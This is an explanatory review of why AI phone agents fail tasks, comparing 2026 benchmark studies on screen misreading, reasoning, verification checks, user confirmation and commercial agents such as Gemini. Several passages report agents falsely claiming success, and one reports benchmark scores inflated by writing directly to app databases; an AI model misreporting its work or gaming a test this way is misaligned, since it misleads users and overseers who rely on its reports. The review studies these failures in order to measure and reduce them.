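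The cause of the errors with advertisements in *SMAN-Bench* is harder to establish. Xu and colleagues think the models never learned what advertisements look like. However, closing an advertisement often means tapping a very small button, so some of the errors may come from inaccurate taps.

### Practice with interruptions

Training can teach an agent to handle pop-ups. Gan and colleagues trained GUI-Owl-7B by reinforcement learning on 600 tasks with pop-ups, and its success rate on test tasks with pop-ups rose from 43.2 to 54.2 per cent. The same training without pop-ups raised it only to 45.3 per cent. Training on sudden exits from an app helped much less, raising the success rate on tasks with such exits from 26.3 to 29.2 per cent.

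Liu and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no training. Before each action, the agent's own model checks whether it is repeating itself, whether its last action worked, whether something is in the way and whether it is still working on the original task. It tries to fix any problem it finds before going on. With these checks, GUI-Owl-7B's failures fell from 60 to 50 on disturbed tasks and from 44 to 35 on undisturbed ones, so the checks seem to catch ordinary mistakes as well as those that follow an interruption.

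## How much task failure comes from misreading the screen

Two phone studies from 2026 reach almost opposite conclusions. In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang and colleagues compared screenshots with interface trees and call problems perceiving the interface the main obstacle to phone automation. In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues found only one reading error in the 1,287 steps they checked from failed attempts.

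Most of the "perception" failures in the first study happened because software could not fetch the interface tree, and the second study checked only whether agents read numbers correctly. Neither study measured how often an agent misjudges a switch, a dialog or a selected item.

### When the software cannot fetch the screen

Zhang and colleagues' test, DailyDroid, has 75 tasks in 25 everyday Android apps, including Settings, Maps, Reddit and Spotify. GPT-4o and o4-mini each attempted every task twice, once with only the interface tree and once with the tree and a screenshot. Of the 300 attempts, 209 failed. One researcher sorted the failures by cause, and the table combines the results for both models.

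| Cause of failure | Tree only | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Software could not fetch the full tree | 52 | 52 |
| Software could not identify a needed element in the tree | 13 | 13 |
| Model chose the wrong action | 17 | 10 |
| Agent could not carry out the right action | 12 | 8 |
| Agent ran out of steps | 3 | 8 |
| Interface was confusing even for people | 5 | 5 |
| Model misjudged its progress | 4 | 3 |
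| Task was impossible or ambiguous | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 108 | 101 |

The first two rows account for 130 of the 209 failures, or 62 per cent. In these cases the tree lacked something the agent needed, such as the title box in a calendar or the search bar in Google Books. Screenshots did not reduce these failures, because the agent could tap only what was in the tree. Sometimes the model correctly identified the button in the screenshot and the next step, but had no way to press the button.

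DailyDroid has no failure category for misreading the screen. The closest is "wrong action", which Zhang and colleagues define as a wrong choice by a model that understands the screen. Yet in one of their examples, a model confused the last name and phone number fields, which could well be a misreading. Even if all 27 failures in this category were misreadings, they would make up only 13 per cent of the total.

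That figure could still be too low. The researchers stopped 124 attempts early, usually within four or five steps, because they judged that a problem with the software or the app had made success impossible. The model might have misread the screen later in those attempts if they had continued.

The balance would also differ for an agent that works from screenshots alone. It could tap a button missing from the tree, but it would have to read every switch and find every tap position from the image. The choice of phone matters too. Zhang and colleagues first tried a simulated Pixel 8 Pro with the latest version of Android, but could not get detailed trees for most system apps, so they went back to Android 11.

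Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, looked for this kind of software fault directly. They confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents, seven of which operate phones. In 88 of the failures, the software gave the agent a picture of the screen that did not match the real one. Judging by the averages they report, in about 39 of these the software linked a target to the wrong place, in about 35 it accepted something that did not exist, and in about 14 it left out part of the screen's state.

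Some of these faults would be easy to mistake for errors by the model. On a desktop computer, UI-TARS-desktop typed a WhatsApp message and tried to click the send button, but the agent's own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent. A reviewer who saw only the screenshots might conclude that the model had missed the button or failed to notice an obstruction.

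Shao and colleagues may also blame the software for some errors that began with a model. One web agent reported saving a file when it had not. They reasonably class this as a missing check in the software, but the model may have produced the false report.

The 88 failures make up 26 per cent of the 335 failures counted, not of failed tasks. The researchers first confirmed 99 failures from bug reports, then searched the other agents for the same faults and counted each one they could reproduce. A fault that rarely ruins a task counts as much as one that ruins every task. More worryingly, they found that 119 of the 335 failures produced wrong behaviour without stopping the agent.

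### One misread number in 1,287 steps

Feng and colleagues built simulated versions of 17 popular apps, including WeChat, Amazon and YouTube, and tested 19 agents on 557 tasks. To find out why agents failed at tasks with numbers, the researchers examined the simulated version of JD, a Chinese shopping app. JD is full of prices, discounts and ratings, so they reasoned that if agents often misread numbers, the errors would show up there.

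The app has 27 tasks that involve counting, adding, comparing or applying a limit. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 17 of them, GPT-5 failed 20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 25. The researchers compared the values the agent had read with those on the screen at every step of these 62 failed attempts. They did this by hand because a model that tends to misread cannot reliably tell whether another model has misread. They found only one misreading, by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

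This is good evidence that these three models can read printed numbers. But the rate per step, 0.08 per cent, may understate the importance of reading errors, because the average failed attempt had about 21 steps and a single misread price could ruin the whole attempt. A reading error occurred in one of the 62 failed attempts, or 1.6 per cent. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 9 per cent, and it should be wider because the three agents attempted the same tasks.

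Feng and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to reasoning, but they reach this conclusion by elimination. Their analysis divides each task into reading the values and reasoning about them. An agent that taps the wrong button or stops scrolling too soon has read every value correctly, so they count this as a reasoning failure.

In another of their examples, agents in the simulated Amazon app had to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. Every total they gave was below the correct one, 3,118.98. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents had not looked through the whole cart, in which case they could have read every visible price correctly and still added up the wrong three.

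The simulated apps also leave out advertisements, live feeds and loading failures, so the audit provides little evidence about screens that change by themselves. Checking numbers would also miss an agent that doesn't notice its taps do nothing. Across all 557 tasks, the same three agents failed 1,109 times. In 206 of those failures (19 per cent), the agent used up all 50 steps and repeated the same action at least three times in a row. Some of the repetition may have been sensible, such as scrolling down a long list, but in other cases the agent may have misjudged what its last action had done.

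### Tasks that demand better perception

Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VenusBench-Mobile*, conclude that weak perception and memory account for most failures. Their test has 149 tasks in 27 Android apps, and the agents receive only screenshots. The researchers rated each task from 1 to 4 on how much it demands of each of five abilities. They then compared success on tasks rated low (1 or 2) and high (3 or 4).

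The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by the two strongest agents. In both, a second model, UI-Venus-72B, located the elements to tap.

| Ability | Gemini 3 Pro, low → high demand | GPT-5.1, low → high demand |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 43 → 24 | 30 → 20 |
| Understanding the instruction | 37 → 37 | 28 → 25 |
| Decision-making | 40 → 35 | 28 → 26 |
| Action | 38 → 27 | 26 → 33 |
| Memory | 41 → 31 | 27 → 27 |

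Both agents' performance dropped most on tasks that demand more perception. Memory is less convincing as a general cause of failure, since GPT-5.1 did equally well on tasks with high and low memory demands.

However, the ratings describe the tasks, not why any attempt failed. A task that demands sharp perception may also be longer or need more precise taps, and the comparison does not separate these effects. "Perception" also covers several skills here. The third level is finding tiny elements precisely, which is largely grounding, and the fourth is following a screen as it changes. One fourth-level task is to pause a sound recording when it is between 14 and 16 seconds long. An agent could read the timer correctly and still fail because its tap arrived too late.

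Agents did worst on tasks that require them to watch a changing screen, such as handling text messages as they arrive. Six of the nine agents, including both in the table, completed none of these tasks, and the other three completed 10 per cent. Slow responses and poor memory could cause these failures as easily as misreading the screen could.

Gong and colleagues also tested how presentation affects performance by running the same 20 tasks in five versions: the original, a dark colour theme, a tablet layout, reworded instructions and instructions in Chinese. The dark theme should confuse an agent that relies on familiar colours to read controls. Gemini 3 Pro completed 35 per cent of the tasks in both the original and the dark version, 30 per cent in the tablet layout and 25 per cent with reworded instructions. GPT-5.1 fell from 40 per cent in the original to 30 per cent in the dark theme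 and 20 per cent in the tablet layout. With 20 tasks per version, a ten-point difference is only two tasks.

Gemini 3 Pro completed at least a quarter of the tasks in each of the five versions, but it completed the same task in all five only 15 per cent of the time. The researchers' description of even the strongest agents as having near-zero success when conditions vary is misleading, because it refers only to the second measure. An agent would also do badly on that measure if its results varied by chance from one run to the next.

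### Misreadings that accompany other errors

The highest estimate of misreading comes from desktop computers. Choi and colleagues used a judge model to label the failures of GPT-5.4-mini on 316 tasks in OSWorld, the live desktop test. The label "visual state misunderstanding", which covers errors such as treating a closed menu as open or misidentifying the selected object, applied to 73.1 per cent of tasks. In a second test, which scores individual recorded actions, the figure was 45.1 per cent.

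The judge was told to calculate these percentages from all tasks, including successful ones. Since the agent completed 18.3 per cent of the OSWorld tasks, roughly nine in ten of its failures must have included a misreading. But the four labels add up to 250 per cent, so failed tasks had about three labels each on average. One misread menu in an attempt of up to 50 steps is enough for a task to get the misreading label, even if the agent recovers and fails for another reason.

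An experiment in the same paper gives a better idea of how much these misreadings matter. Choi and colleagues gave the agent examples from earlier tasks in three forms. The first used full screenshots, and the second used only the part of each screenshot that the action had affected. The third also matched the examples to the current step and added a check that showed the agent how to recover when something seemed wrong. The figures are percentages of all tasks.

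| Examples given | Completed | Misread the screen | Planning or reasoning error | Missed a hidden operation | Missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 73.1 | 82.6 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
| Full screenshots | 20.4 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 36.1 |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8 | 68.3 | 72.4 | 60.3 | 32.1 |
| Cropped and selected, with recovery | 27.2 | 32.3 | 67.1 | 52.5 | 22.5 |

Between the last two rows, the share of tasks with a misreading fell from 68.3 to 32.3 per cent, but the success rate rose by only 1.4 points, or about four tasks. Most of the misreadings that disappeared were therefore not the only obstacle to success. Either the agent also had other problems, such as a bad plan, or the judge labelled misreadings that did not affect the outcome.

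Cropping the screenshots, by contrast, barely changed the rate of misreading but raised the success rate by 5.4 points, and the agent missed far fewer hidden operations. On these desktop tasks, knowing that a command was inside a menu may have mattered more than reading the menu correctly. Phones have fewer nested menus, and most phone apps have no keyboard shortcuts, so this could be different on phones.

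### Whether more reasoning helps

If poor reasoning causes most failures, a model should do better when it reasons for longer. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?*, Zhang, Gao and Xu (2026) tested this on six models that can answer with or without a long written chain of reasoning. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025.

Reasoning improved accuracy on recorded Android tasks by an average of only 0.75 per cent. On the live tasks in AndroidWorld, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by an average of 6.3 points across three agent designs but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2.7. In a test of locating elements on phone screens, reasoning lowered Gemini's accuracy by almost 30 points with some answer formats.

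Results changed more, in both directions, than these averages show. On 12 per cent of AndroidWorld tasks, Gemini succeeded without reasoning but failed with it, and on about 9 per cent the opposite happened. Some of these reversals are probably ordinary variation between runs. But in the locating test, Gemini found the target without reasoning and missed it with reasoning on 36 per cent of questions. The reverse happened on about 8 per cent, and that difference is too large to be chance.

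The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it sometimes misdescribed details of the screen. In other cases the reasoning was sound but the final action contradicted it. Longer reasoning cannot correct a misread switch unless the model looks at the switch again, and it gives the model more chances to build on the mistake. The researchers also found faults in the tests, such as vague instructions and scoring that rejected correct actions.

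This result is compatible with Feng and colleagues' audit. An agent can read prices correctly but add them up wrong, and the same agent can gain nothing from extra reasoning when the problem is the position of a small icon. The models also differ in age, and newer ones may benefit more from extra reasoning.

### How a misreading becomes a planning error

Researchers can disagree about the cause of even a single failure. For example, a user might ask an agent to stop a shopping app's promotional notifications, and the agent might find the right page but misread one switch.

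| Step | What the screen shows | What the agent concludes and does | Likely label for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notification page, with "Promotions" on | Concludes that promotions are already off and leaves the page | Misreading |
| 2 | The shopping app's home page | Decides that the alerts must come from a setting inside the app and opens the account menu | None, since this follows from step 1 |
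| 3 | Account menu, with "Promotional emails" on | Turns off promotional emails | Planning error or missing knowledge |
| 4 | Account menu, with "Promotional emails" off | Reports that the notifications are off | False success |

A reviewer who looks for the first mistake will call this a misreading, while one who looks for the action that produced the wrong result will choose step 3 and say the agent had a bad plan or did not know the difference between emails and notifications. If the record omits the agent's reasoning for step 1, nobody can tell that it misread the switch, because a sensible agent might have left the page for another reason.

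The attempt would also get different labels under each scheme. Choi and colleagues could give it two labels, one for the misreading and one for the planning error. DailyDroid would probably count it as a wrong action by a model that understood the screen. Feng and colleagues would record no reading error in their audit, because the agent did not misread a number.

A missed tap can also look like a misreading. If the agent tries to turn off promotions, misses the switch and assumes that the tap worked, it will write "promotions are off" in its next note.

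Researchers could settle such cases by returning the agent to the notification page, telling it that the switch is on and letting it continue. If it then completes the task, the misreading caused the failure. If it still goes to the account menu, reading the switch correctly would not have prevented the failure. None of these studies ran this test on whole phone tasks, although *See, Think, Act* tried something similar with single actions.

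### What a high success rate can hide

Success rates vary so much between tests that no single figure describes how well agents operate phones. HyMobileAgent scored 82.6 per cent on AndroidWorld, while GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's best result on MobileWorld was 46.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 19 agents on AppSim-Bench, with 50.3 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro led on VenusBench-Mobile with 36.9 per cent. Newer models may well score higher on the last three tests.

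Part of the difference comes from the apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* found that agents do worse in unfamiliar ones. Task length also matters. On AppSim-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 58.9 per cent of tasks that take a person up to five steps, but 28.1 per cent of those that take eleven or more.

Agents also tend to fail the same tasks. On AppSim-Bench, all 19 agents failed the same 159 of the 557 tasks, and only two tasks were completed by every agent. An agent could therefore have a good average and still fail nearly every task of one kind. On VenusBench-Mobile, Gemini 3 Pro completed 75 per cent of the tasks with interruptions such as incoming calls, but none of those that required it to watch a changing screen.

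Completed tasks may contain misreadings too. When Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on AppSim-Bench, it used about twice as many actions as the human reference route, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used four times as many. Some of the extra actions may have been harmless detours, but others may have been attempts to undo mistakes. Feng and colleagues examined the steps only in failed attempts. Their automatic scoring checks whether the requested change took place, so it might not detect other settings the agent changed along the way.

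Scoring can also depend on a model's ability to read a screen. For 90 of the 149 tasks in VenusBench-Mobile, a Qwen3-VL model decides whether the agent succeeded, sometimes from the final screenshot.

The share of failures caused by misreading also depends on how often an agent fails for other reasons. Suppose misreading causes five failures in every 100 attempts. If the agent fails 70 times in total, those five make up 7 per cent of its failures. If better planning and more accurate taps cut the total to 18, the same five failures make up 28 per cent. Misreading could therefore account for a growing share of failures as agents improve, even if they read screens no worse.

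## What reading errors mean for trusting a phone agent

An agent that gets 95 per cent of its steps right may sound dependable, but a phone task can take 20 steps. If every step has to succeed and the steps fail independently, the chance of completing the task is

*p*ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of getting one step right and *n* is the number of steps. At 99 per cent per step, an agent would complete 82 per cent of 20-step tasks. At 95 per cent, it would complete only 36 per cent. If it caught and repaired half of its errors, its effective error rate would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent per step, and it would complete 60 per cent. To complete 90 per cent, it would need to get about 99.5 per cent of steps right.

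### Why real tasks don't follow the formula

Errors tend to cluster in certain tasks, which makes the average success rate higher than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent gets every step right in half of its tasks and 90 per cent of steps right in the other half. It gets 95 per cent of steps right on average, but it completes all of the first group of tasks and 12 per cent of the second, or 56 per cent of tasks overall.

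*Coati* shows that an agent's failures can cluster on the same tasks across repeated attempts. Running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agent completed an average of 86.5 per cent of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks over three trials. If every task had been equally likely to succeed, the agent would have completed about 65 per cent of them in all three trials, but it completed 81.9 per cent. Some users would therefore rarely see a failure, while others would see the same task fail repeatedly.

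Errors that cluster at one necessary step have the opposite effect. An agent that always gets the first 19 steps of a task right but can never operate the date picker at the twentieth will never complete the task, even though it gets 95 per cent of the steps right.

Recovering from errors raises the success rate, though each repair adds steps that can also go wrong. The rate is also higher when some steps don't matter. If only five of the 20 steps have to be right, an agent that is 95 per cent accurate on each step completes 77 per cent of tasks.

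In the earlier OmniGUI results, the formula underestimates how many whole tasks Gemini 3 Pro got right. The model got 63.6 per cent of steps right in tasks that averaged 3.6 steps, so the formula predicts a whole-task success rate of about 20 per cent, but the actual rate was 33.4 per cent. OmniGUI uses recorded screens and gives no credit for recovery, so the difference must come from clustering and from the mix of short and long tasks.

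### Ranking errors by cost

The formula also treats all errors alike. *SeerGuard* (2026), which proposes a safety check for phone agents, warns that one wrong tap can trigger a purchase, leak private data, delete files or change a system setting. How much harm an error does depends largely on whether the user can undo it and how soon they find out. The table lists errors roughly from least to most harmful, with false reports last because their harm depends on what they hide.

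| Error | Can the user undo it? | When would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scroll | Yes, by scrolling back | Probably never, but it rarely matters |
| Wrong item in a shopping cart | Yes, before paying | At checkout |
| Privacy switch left on | Yes, but not the sharing that has already happened | Perhaps never |
| Payment sent by mistake | Only with a refund | On the receipt or bank statement |
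| False report of success | Depends on the error behind it | When the consequences appear |

A mistaken payment usually does more immediate harm than a wrong privacy setting, but it leaves a receipt. The privacy setting takes one tap to correct, but the app may collect data for months before anyone checks it. A false report of success makes either error worse because it gives the user a reason not to check.

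Researchers measure false reports of success in two ways. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) counts them as a share of failed tasks. Its system, which runs several agents in parallel, reported success in 111 of the 125 tasks it failed. *Coati* counts them as a share of the tasks the agent reports as complete, which is more useful to someone who has just received a "done" message. That share was 5.4 per cent, although about a third of *Coati*'s failures came with a report of success.

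A high success rate doesn't remove the problem. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) describes a desktop agent that completed 77.5 per cent of OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, but its most common failure was still false completion.

### Checking the interface tree

Software can look up a switch's setting in the interface tree and compare it with the setting the user asked for. This could catch a model's misreading of the knob, but the software also has to know what the switch controls. In the newer app collection studied in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, descriptions are missing from about 43 per cent of the elements that need one, and from 73 per cent of input controls. These figures are upper limits, because the tree doesn't show whether an image is decorative or needs a description. They also count only missing descriptions, and the tree can still correctly list a switch without a description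 as on.

A tree may also keep "ghost" targets that a dialog has covered, according to *ScaleCUA* (2025). *UIAnchor* (2026) adds that custom drawing and constantly changing feeds can leave trees incomplete.

The agent can even cause elements to go missing from the tree. *Coati* shows its progress in a small window on top of other apps. While that window accepted touches, Android marked almost everything beneath it as invisible, and the tree kept only 2 of 63 elements. When the window let touches pass through, the tree kept 62.

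The tree is therefore most useful as a second reading of the screen. The agent can continue if the tree and the screenshot agree, and look again or ask the user if they conflict. Ordinary software should compare the two, since some models follow the tree even when the screenshot contradicts it.

### Asking a second model

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, an agent might misread the screen at 5 per cent of its steps, while a second model with the same error rate checks every reading. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong at 0.25 per cent of steps, and the chance of completing 20 steps without an uncorrected misreading rises from 36 to 95 per cent. If the second model repeats half of the first model's mistakes, the chance rises to 60 per cent instead. The 95 and 60 per cent figures assume that the agent repairs every error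 the checker finds and that false alarms do no harm.

The wrong toggle labels in *See, Think, Act* suggested that models share some mistakes. A checker may also approve too readily. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) calls this "agreement bias" and proposes a way to reduce it. The improved checker still accepted some failed attempts, mainly because of the underlying model's limits in perception and reasoning.

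Models that check a phone agent's work do better when they receive selected evidence instead of raw screenshots. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a judge model agreed with people 58 to 72 per cent of the time when it saw the raw images, and 89 to 97 per cent of the time when a separate step had first extracted the relevant evidence. But if the extraction step misreads a switch, the error will carry over to the judge's assessment.

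*Coati* gives a model the final screen, the last screen from every other app the agent used and a record of any repeated actions, then asks whether the task is complete. Of the completions the agent reported, 9 of 112 (8.0 per cent) were false without this audit and the agent's other checks, compared with 16 of 299 (5.4 per cent) with them. This difference could be due to chance.

The audit probably rejected many correct claims of completion and sent the agent back to work it had already finished. Over three trials, it rejected 61 claims, and the agent went on to complete 40 of those tasks. If all 40 would otherwise have failed, the audit should have raised the success rate by more than 11 points. But the agent completed 89.7 per cent of tasks in its single trial without the checks, slightly more than its average with them.

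### Rereading the screen before and after committing

An agent can also check the screen again just before a step that is hard to reverse. Before tapping a button such as "submit", "send" or "pay", *Coati* in its faster mode has a model check whether the screen shows every value the user asked for. In one trial on a real phone, this check stopped an order for two copies when the user had asked for three. However, the check skips switches, so it would not catch a wrong privacy setting.

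The agent should also check the result after it acts. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 web tasks twice, once on a normal website and once on a version with a fault that a competent user could get around. In one group of tests, the site reported success without saving anything, and six agents failed 70 per cent of these runs. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false confirmation and finished without checking the order's status.

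Across all the faulty sites, between 54 and 85 per cent of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. Researchers had broken these sites on purpose, and ordinary apps go wrong less often, so the rates should be lower in everyday use. Often the six agents did not check whether the site had saved the change. They received the pages as text, so misread images cannot explain their errors.

The faults lowered people's success rate by 10 points on the first attempt, compared with 18 to 28 points for the six agents.

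Where the agent looks also matters. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) describes agents that operate Android through text commands. After changing a stored value, some read the same value back and took this as proof of success, without checking whether the app was using the new value. Looking again at a switch that has just moved is a similarly weak test. Closing the notification page and reopening it is better, because the app may then have to load the saved setting.

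Some errors do not show up on the final screen. *Coati* had to hide six sold items in a marketplace app but hid only one. The other five were further down the list, so a check of the final screen passed. In another task, it tapped the end of the brightness slider. The slider then looked full, but the setting was still below its maximum.

### Asking the user to confirm

Unlike a second model, the user knows what they wanted, but people stop reading prompts when they see too many. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

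*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. Some cases involved both. Most of the reports did not involve phone tasks, but a phone user who sees a prompt for every tap could easily come to rely on automatic approval too.

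*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent that asks more often can be less safe. One answer is to save questions for risky steps. *CORA* (2026) estimates the risk of each phone action, then carries out the action, stops or asks the user, depending on how much harm the user is willing to accept. This works well only if its model recognises the risky screen.

If the agent misreads a cart and asks "Order one coffee?", the user may approve a cart that contains four items. The confirmation prompt has to show the cart itself so that the user can catch the mistake.

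### Phone agents on sale in late 2026

Gemini's screen automation, which is in beta, leaves the last step of a purchase to the user. It can order food and groceries, request rides and book restaurants in selected apps. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* that Google extended it from the US and South Korea to the UK, India and Japan in November 2026. The feature runs on recent Pixel and Samsung Galaxy phones.

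Google's *Android Computer Control* describes the underlying system, in which the assistant opens an app on a virtual display in the background and operates it from screenshots. Android asks the user's permission before the assistant operates an app for the first time. The assistant can hand control back to the user, for example to confirm a transaction.

The June 2026 version of Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* sets out what happens at consequential steps:

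- The user places the order or confirms the ride.
- Gemini may ask the user to take over for passwords, payment details, sign-ins and new accounts.
- Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before it sends a message or changes a delivery address.

The same page warns that Gemini might nevertheless buy something without permission, add the wrong quantity or report that a task is done when it isn't. Google holds the user responsible for such mistakes and calls monitoring the most important protection. Its sales page, *Task Assistance with Gemini*, promises "complete control of every action".

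Google's *Android's Agentic Future* says that Gemini is "designed to require user confirmation" before purchases. Neither this page nor the help page explains whether separate software enforces the rule or Gemini has to recognise the purchase screen itself. If Gemini has to recognise the screen, it might mistake a "buy now" button for "add to cart" and not stop to ask for confirmation.

Other agents have similar rules. Anthropic's Claude Duet asks before it sends messages or signs documents, according to *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (Grush, 2026). It runs on a remote virtual machine and cannot change the phone's own settings. Google's separate browser agent lets users review planned tasks one by one, but its help page also describes a "Confirm all" button, which encourages users to approve tasks without checking each one and so makes confirmation unreliable.

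Reviews show some of the mistakes users meet, but not how common they are. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) found that Gemini compared Uber fares well but needed some back-and-forth to order groceries and coffee. In *外媒實測Gemini在Pixel 10代辦*, a Chinese-language report on the same test, 林 (2026) writes that Gemini added an entire old order to the cart when asked to reorder a coffee. It also chose some wrong groceries and turned a time picker too far.

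The time picker mistake suggests the agent had trouble operating a control precisely, while the coffee order mistake could have come from misreading the screen or not knowing what a "reorder" button does. Singh could correct either mistake before paying. Taking over partway through a task may be harder, since 林 notes that, according to Google's help page in late November, Pixel 10 users could stop a task but not take control of it.

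These rules protect most against the errors that users are most likely to notice anyway. A purchase has a checkout page, but a privacy switch usually takes effect at once and may never prompt a confirmation. Google's experimental Device Help can already change settings such as brightness and dark mode. In *We tried Gemini's new Device Help feature on the Pixel 11*, Sood (2026) found it promising but got inconsistent instructions for one of the phone's features.

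### What a benchmark score would have to report

By October 2026, the top seven entries on AndroidWorld's public leaderboard had scored between 97.4 and 100 per cent. Scores depend heavily on what the test allows, so these results don't show that phone agents rarely fail. *Coati*'s developers ran three other agents that had scored about 90 per cent in their own developers' tests. The three completed between 59 and 78 per cent of tasks when they all used the same Gemini model and AndroidWorld's official limit on steps. Their normal settings allow up to about 120 steps, while the official limit for a simple task is about ten. Some of their reported successes also came from writing directly to an app's database, which requires no screen reading.

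The developers chose the conditions, and their own agent came first. Still, the comparison shows why a score should come with the exact model version, the agent software, the phone and Android version, the step limit and the kinds of access the agent had.

To support a decision to delegate, a benchmark would also have to report how often the agent misreads the state of switches, selected items and dialogs. The test should include controls that are already set correctly, since many agents tap them anyway. It should also report what share of reported successes are false, and include some impossible tasks. The best agent succeeded on only 25 per cent of the impossible tasks in *WindowsWorld* (2026), a desktop test. Scores for partial progress are no substitute, since Gemini 3 Flash earned 50 per cent for intermediate steps in the same test but reached the correct final result in only 20 per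 cent of tasks.

Tests should also use live screens, with pop-ups, slow pages and disappearing messages, and should count a tap that comes too late as a failure. Repeating the tests would show whether the agent fails occasionally or on the same tasks every time.

Measuring the rate of rare but serious errors takes much larger tests. If an agent makes no unapproved payments in 116 tasks, its true rate of such payments could still be as high as about 2.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tasks with no unapproved payments.

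*Coati* reports more of this than most papers, including the model, the simulated phone, the results of repeated trials and the rate of false success. It does not give a rate for misread switches or dialogs, and AndroidWorld barely tests whether an agent acts in time.

### Delegating now or waiting

The case for delegating now rests on tasks where mistakes are minor and easy to see. An agent can be useful without being perfect. People make mistakes too, and their reference score on AndroidWorld is 80 per cent, below *Coati*'s average. Suppose an agent saves its user two minutes per task and one in 20 of its success reports is false. Delegating still saves time on average if a false report takes less than 40 minutes to put right. Mistakes in filling a grocery cart take far less time than that to fix, especially if the user checks the cart before paying.

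People who prefer to wait can point out that nobody knows these rates for a particular user's apps. The published figures come mostly from simulated phones and a limited set of tasks. If the user has to watch the agent, as Google advises, it saves much less time. Some harms, such as a leaked location or a message to the wrong person, cannot be measured in minutes. Models are also improving quickly, so users may lose little by waiting a few months.

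The evidence favours letting an agent prepare a shopping or ride order while the user checks the final screen and pays. Settings call for more caution, even though they seem less risky than payments. Someone who asks an agent to turn off location sharing should open the settings page afterwards and check the switch. If that takes as long as changing the setting by hand, there is little reason to delegate the change yet.
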